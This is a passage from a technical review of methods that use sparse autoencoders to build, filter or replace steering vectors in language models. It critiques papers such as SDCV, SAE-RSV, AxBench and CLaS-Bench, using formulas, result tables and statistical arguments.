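Subtracting within pairs removes whatever the two versions share, such as the subject of the question. Averaging over pairs shrinks accidental differences but doesn't remove them entirely. For example, if the desired answer is randomly labelled A or B, each pair adds plus or minus one unit along the direction that separates the two letters. The average typically still contains 0.14 units of this with 50 pairs, and 0.05 with 340.

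Averaging doesn't shrink a difference that always points the same way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, takes the examples that contain a concept from GPT-4o-mini and the examples without it from the model being steered. A vector made from these texts probably contains some of GPT-4o-mini's writing style, however many examples go into it.

An SAE might separate the concept from such differences. As with search vectors, it matters whether the encoding comes before or after the averaging.

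### Encoding the finished vector

The simplest approach is to encode the finished steering vector as if it were an ordinary activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this is misleading. They made a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to be corrected, from 340 pairs at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They encoded this vector and a vector of zeros with a Gemma Scope SAE, and four of the five most active latents were the same. The strongest had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

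Before its threshold, an encoder computes $W_{enc}x + b_{enc}$, so encoding a vector of zeros shows the effect of the biases alone. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the biases dominate the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. The model's activations have large components that barely depend on the text, and the encoder learns biases that cancel them. For the strongest latent above, ordinary activations give a very negative dot product, which a large positive bias brings back to around zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the constant component, and scaling the difference doesn't restore it, but the encoder still adds the bias.

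A standard encoder also cannot produce negative coefficients. A latent that is more active on the negative examples should have a negative coefficient in the steering vector, but the encoder can only give it zero. Of the latents that were active on either the positive or the negative examples, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative ones.

The encoder can also assign a negative coefficient to the wrong latent. One latent was active mainly on the negative examples, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the direction of another latent, which was rarely active on either set. A vector with a component of −1 along the first direction has a component of +0.82 along the second, so the irrelevant latent appears active. Signed latents like those of AbsTopK would allow the negative value but would not restore the missing constant component.

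Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each example separately and subtracting the codes. Let $z$ be the code of an activation, $D$ the decoder's matrix of directions, $b$ its bias and $e$ the reconstruction error. Then $h = Dz + b + e$, and the steering vector splits exactly into

$$v = D(\bar z^+ - \bar z^-) + (\bar e^+ - \bar e^-)$$

where the bars are averages over the positive and negative examples. Coefficients can now be negative, and the SAE encodes only ordinary activations. The last term is the part of the vector that no latent accounts for. It need not be small, since the errors of an SAE are structured and do not average out like random noise.

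### SDCV amplifies latents and deletes nothing

SDCV encodes activations with a sparse autoencoder before computing the steering vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) score each latent by how well its activation distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, and select the $k$ highest-scoring latents. For every example, they multiply the selected latents by a constant $m$, leave the others unchanged, decode the result and add the reconstruction error back. They then compute a steering vector from these edited activations in the usual way.

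What this does to the vector is easy to derive. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the general formula for an edit that keeps the error, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$. In SDCV, $z' - z$ equals $(m-1)z_j$ for a selected latent $j$ and zero for any other. With $S$ as the selected set and $d_j$ as the decoder direction of latent $j$,

$$h' = h + (m-1)\sum_{j\in S} z_j d_j$$

Taking the average over the positive examples and subtracting the average over the negative ones gives

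$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in S}(\bar z_j^+ - \bar z_j^-)\,d_j$$

The old vector is still there in full, including everything it owes to unselected latents and to the reconstruction error. SDCV is therefore an amplifier, despite the word "denoising" in the title. (The formula holds for difference-in-means. Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to linear probes, whose weights come out of training and have no such simple form.)

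Amplifying the selected part of a vector can still work as a filter if the vector's length is held fixed. The original vector is $v = s + r$, where $s$ is the selected part and $r$ is the rest, and amplifying gives $v' = ms + r$. If $s$ and $r$ are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, the cosine between $v$ and $s$ is 0.45. With $m = 5$, the cosine between $v'$ and $s$ is 0.93, and rescaling $v'$ to the length of $v$ removes most of $r$. Without rescaling, $v'$ is 2.4 times as long as $v$, and the stronger push might raise the success rate by itself. A fair comparison therefore has to test $v$ at its own best strength.

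The size of $k$ also matters. Zhao and colleagues tried values up to 50,000, out of 131,072 latents. If the selection is so broad that it includes every latent that differs between the two sets, the formula becomes

$$v' = mv - (m-1)(\bar e^+ - \bar e^-)$$

In that case only the reconstruction error loses weight relative to the rest, and the method no longer distinguishes relevant latents from irrelevant ones.

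On a Llama model, SDCV raised the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts, although the abstract gives the range as 4 to 16. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so these gains amount to one to eight prompts. If eight prompts went from failure to success and none went the other way, a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time. If twelve improved and four got worse, the gain would be the same, but the probability would be about 8 per cent. A gain of one or two prompts is very weak evidence of an improvement. On a Gemma model, four comparisons showed no gain and one showed a loss of 2 points.

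Searching for the best settings makes the gains look larger than they are. Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations, from seven values of $k$ and five of $m$, and don't mention using separate prompts to choose among them. If every combination had a true success rate of 50 per cent and their results were independent, the best of the 35 would score about 65 per cent on 50 prompts. The real combinations give similar vectors, so the inflation must be smaller than 15 points, but the largest reported gain is only 16 points.

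To check whether the unselected latents are noise, Zhao and colleagues also tried amplifying them in place of the selected ones. This tests whether the latents chosen by the score are better for steering than the rejected ones. Worse steering would not show that the rejected latents do harm at their normal strength, because multiplying almost anything in an activation by a large number can spoil the output. Removing the rejected latents from $v$ and restoring its length would directly test whether they are noise.

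### SAE-RSV and vectors from 50 examples

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE-RSV, which, by contrast, uses subtraction. It was designed for vectors made from small samples, where accidental differences are largest. Wang, Wu and colleagues used 50 pairs for each of five behaviours and an SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

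The method first finds the latents that are more active on the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini reads a description of each and decides whether it has anything to do with the behaviour. For myopic reward, the preference for a quick payoff, the relevant latents included one for urgency and limited time, and the rejected ones included one for numbers and statistics. On average, GPT-4o-mini rejected 104 latents per behaviour and accepted 7.6. The method then looks for latents that the examples missed but whose descriptions resemble those of the accepted ones, and adds about ten of them. The final vector is

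$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{noise} + \alpha_3 v_{useful}$$

where $v_{noise}$ is a weighted average of the rejected directions and $v_{useful}$ is a plain average of the added ones. These are the success rates on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour, as percentages:

| Behaviour | No steering | Plain vector | Noise subtracted | Latents added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
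| Corrigibility | 88 | 86 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
| Hallucination | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Myopic reward | 24 | 34 | 38 | 40 | 44 |
| Survival instinct | 72 | 78 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Average | 37.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 56.4 |

Subtracting noise gained nine answers out of 250, and adding latents gained 18. Adding latents brings in outside knowledge rather than removing noise, because the method uses the descriptions to identify which latents ought to matter.

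The subtraction is also rough, because each rejected latent is weighted by its average activation on the positive examples rather than by the difference between its averages on the positive and negative examples. A latent that averages 10 on the positive examples and 9.9 on the negative ones contributes only 0.1 to the steering vector, but it gets one of the largest weights in $v_{noise}$. Subtracting $v_{noise}$ can easily overshoot and leave the steering vector pointing away from that latent.

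Wang, Wu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each behaviour. For corrigibility, they report results for 25 combinations of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. Success ranged from 86 to 98 per cent, with a median of 90, and the table shows the best result. A typical setting succeeded on two more prompts than the plain vector, and the best setting succeeded on six more.

On sycophancy, the only behaviour tested at different sample sizes, the method's relative advantage stayed about the same from 10 pairs to 1,000. It should have shrunk if the method worked mainly by removing accidental differences, because averaging over more pairs also reduces those. The added latents could explain the steady advantage, and so could irrelevant differences that are systematic, which averaging does not remove.

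Using descriptions does seem to help. SRPS, an earlier method that extracts SAE features for playing a given role, averaged 39.2 per cent on the same questions, worse than the plain vector. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, selecting latents by activity alone often picks ones for punctuation or very common words.

### A single latent as the steering vector

Much of the dispute over SAEs and steering concerns a simpler method, which adds the decoder direction of a single latent instead of an averaged vector. *AxBench* tested this method on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. The competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

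A language model gave each steered answer up to 2 points for including the concept, up to 2 for following the instruction and up to 2 for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Unlike the tests of SDCV and SAE-RSV, this one explicitly separated tuning from evaluation, with five instructions for choosing the steering strength and five others for the score. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text:

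| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. Difference-in-means won 58.7 per cent of direct comparisons against the SAE latents chosen by description, with ties counted as half. Both methods did far worse than prompting.

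Choosing the latent with labelled examples greatly improved concept detection but did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe, which doesn't use an SAE, was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the SAEs' poor result to bad descriptions of the latents, which tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas.

These results show that a vector with some irrelevant content, such as GPT-4o-mini's style, can still steer better than a single SAE latent. They don't show whether an SAE can remove such content from a dense vector, because the SAE method doesn't start from one.

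### Where the gap in CLaS-Bench comes from

The SAE method in *CLaS-Bench* is closer to a filtered vector. It encodes text in each language, averages the codes, and takes the difference $\Delta$ between the target and source languages. During steering, it adds this difference to the code of the current activation, decodes the result and restores the reconstruction error $\epsilon$. Leaving out the biases, the new activation is

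$$D\left(f + \alpha\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right) + \epsilon \;=\; h + \alpha\,\frac{D\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is ordinary steering with a fixed dense vector, and no activation becomes sparser. The exact split given earlier shows that $D\Delta$ is the difference-in-means vector minus its error term. So if both methods had used the same layer, data and effective strength, the whole gap between 84.5 and 42.3 would come from the part of the language difference that the SAE does not reconstruct.

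The two methods were not tested under the same conditions, though. The dense vector was applied at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25. This did not put the SAE method at a disadvantage, since an SAE was also available at layer 20 and the method worked best at 25. The steering strength is a bigger doubt, because the text gives 15 as the best value for the SAE method, while the list of final settings gives 5. The dense vector is also normalised to length 1 in activation space, whereas $\Delta$ is normalised to length 1 in latent space, so the length of $D\Delta$ depends on how the decoder directions overlap.

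The separate scores suggest that the SAE vector was too weak or badly aimed more often than it damaged the answers. It produced the right language in 29.5 per cent of answers, against 83.5 per cent for the dense vector, but its relevance score was closer, at 74.3 against 85.5. Results also varied widely between languages. The SAE vector scored 85.4 for Chinese and 69.7 for Ukrainian, but only 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, where the dense vector scored 84.6 and 96.9. *CLaS-Bench* offers one possible explanation, which is that the SAE's training text covered some languages poorly. An SAE trained on very little Vietnamese would leave much of what is specific to Vietnamese in its reconstruction error.

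Selecting a few coordinates did not in itself hurt performance. Another method in the benchmark selects the small share of the model's own neurons that are active in few languages and sets them to their average values for the target language. It scored 80.1, close to the dense vector's score, and slightly beat the dense vector on the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B, 84.2 to 83.1.

### Choosing latents by their effect

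If latents that detect a concept often fail to produce it, it would be better to select latents by their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes. They choose latents with an output score that measures this effect. Selecting latents by the texts that activate them will tend to find input features.

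*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the existing descriptions of latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matches a tag such as "baseball" if it is active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site. To steer, they held the chosen latent at a fixed value on every token and kept the reconstruction error.

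On Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several sites steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where it scored around 0.6, but prompting was still better. However, the "simple baselines" that the title says SAEs can outperform were scores taken from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their own concepts, it improved too, which suggests that common tags are easier to steer towards than the old descriptions. They argue that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept. But nobody ran difference-in-means on the new concepts, and it might have improved just as much.

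Steering can also raise the concept score at the expense of the answer. With a latent for China held at a high value, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The response received full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, and they could not get it to work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

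Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, and it mattered little whether the SAE had around ten active latents per token or many more. Better labels therefore seem to explain more of the improvement than the causal test or the degree of sparsity.

A study of 90 SAEs strengthens the case for the causal test. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained five SAE designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models. They compared how well a language model could predict each SAE's latents from descriptions with how well those latents steered. Across all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time (Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.298). The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents and a coefficient of 0.54. With 520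 or 820 active latents, the coefficient was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero.

They then chose latents by a new rule. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. Latents that caused a large change in either direction became candidates for steering. This rule raised steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent over selection by output score. Among the latents it selected, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

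Keeping only the most influential latents also changes which concepts are tested, because each latent comes with its own concept. These scores don't account for that change. A researcher who wants to make a model less sycophantic can't replace sycophancy with another concept just because that concept has a powerful latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose experiments that apply the same selection rules to different dictionaries and give dense directions the same labels and amount of tuning.

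He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, avoid the problem by starting from the behaviour. They use labelled examples to learn a steering vector in the SAE's latent space, and find that a small subspace is enough for effective steering. The labels separate signal from noise, as GPT-4o-mini's judgements do in SAE-RSV, and the SAE provides a set of coordinates of which a few can be enough.
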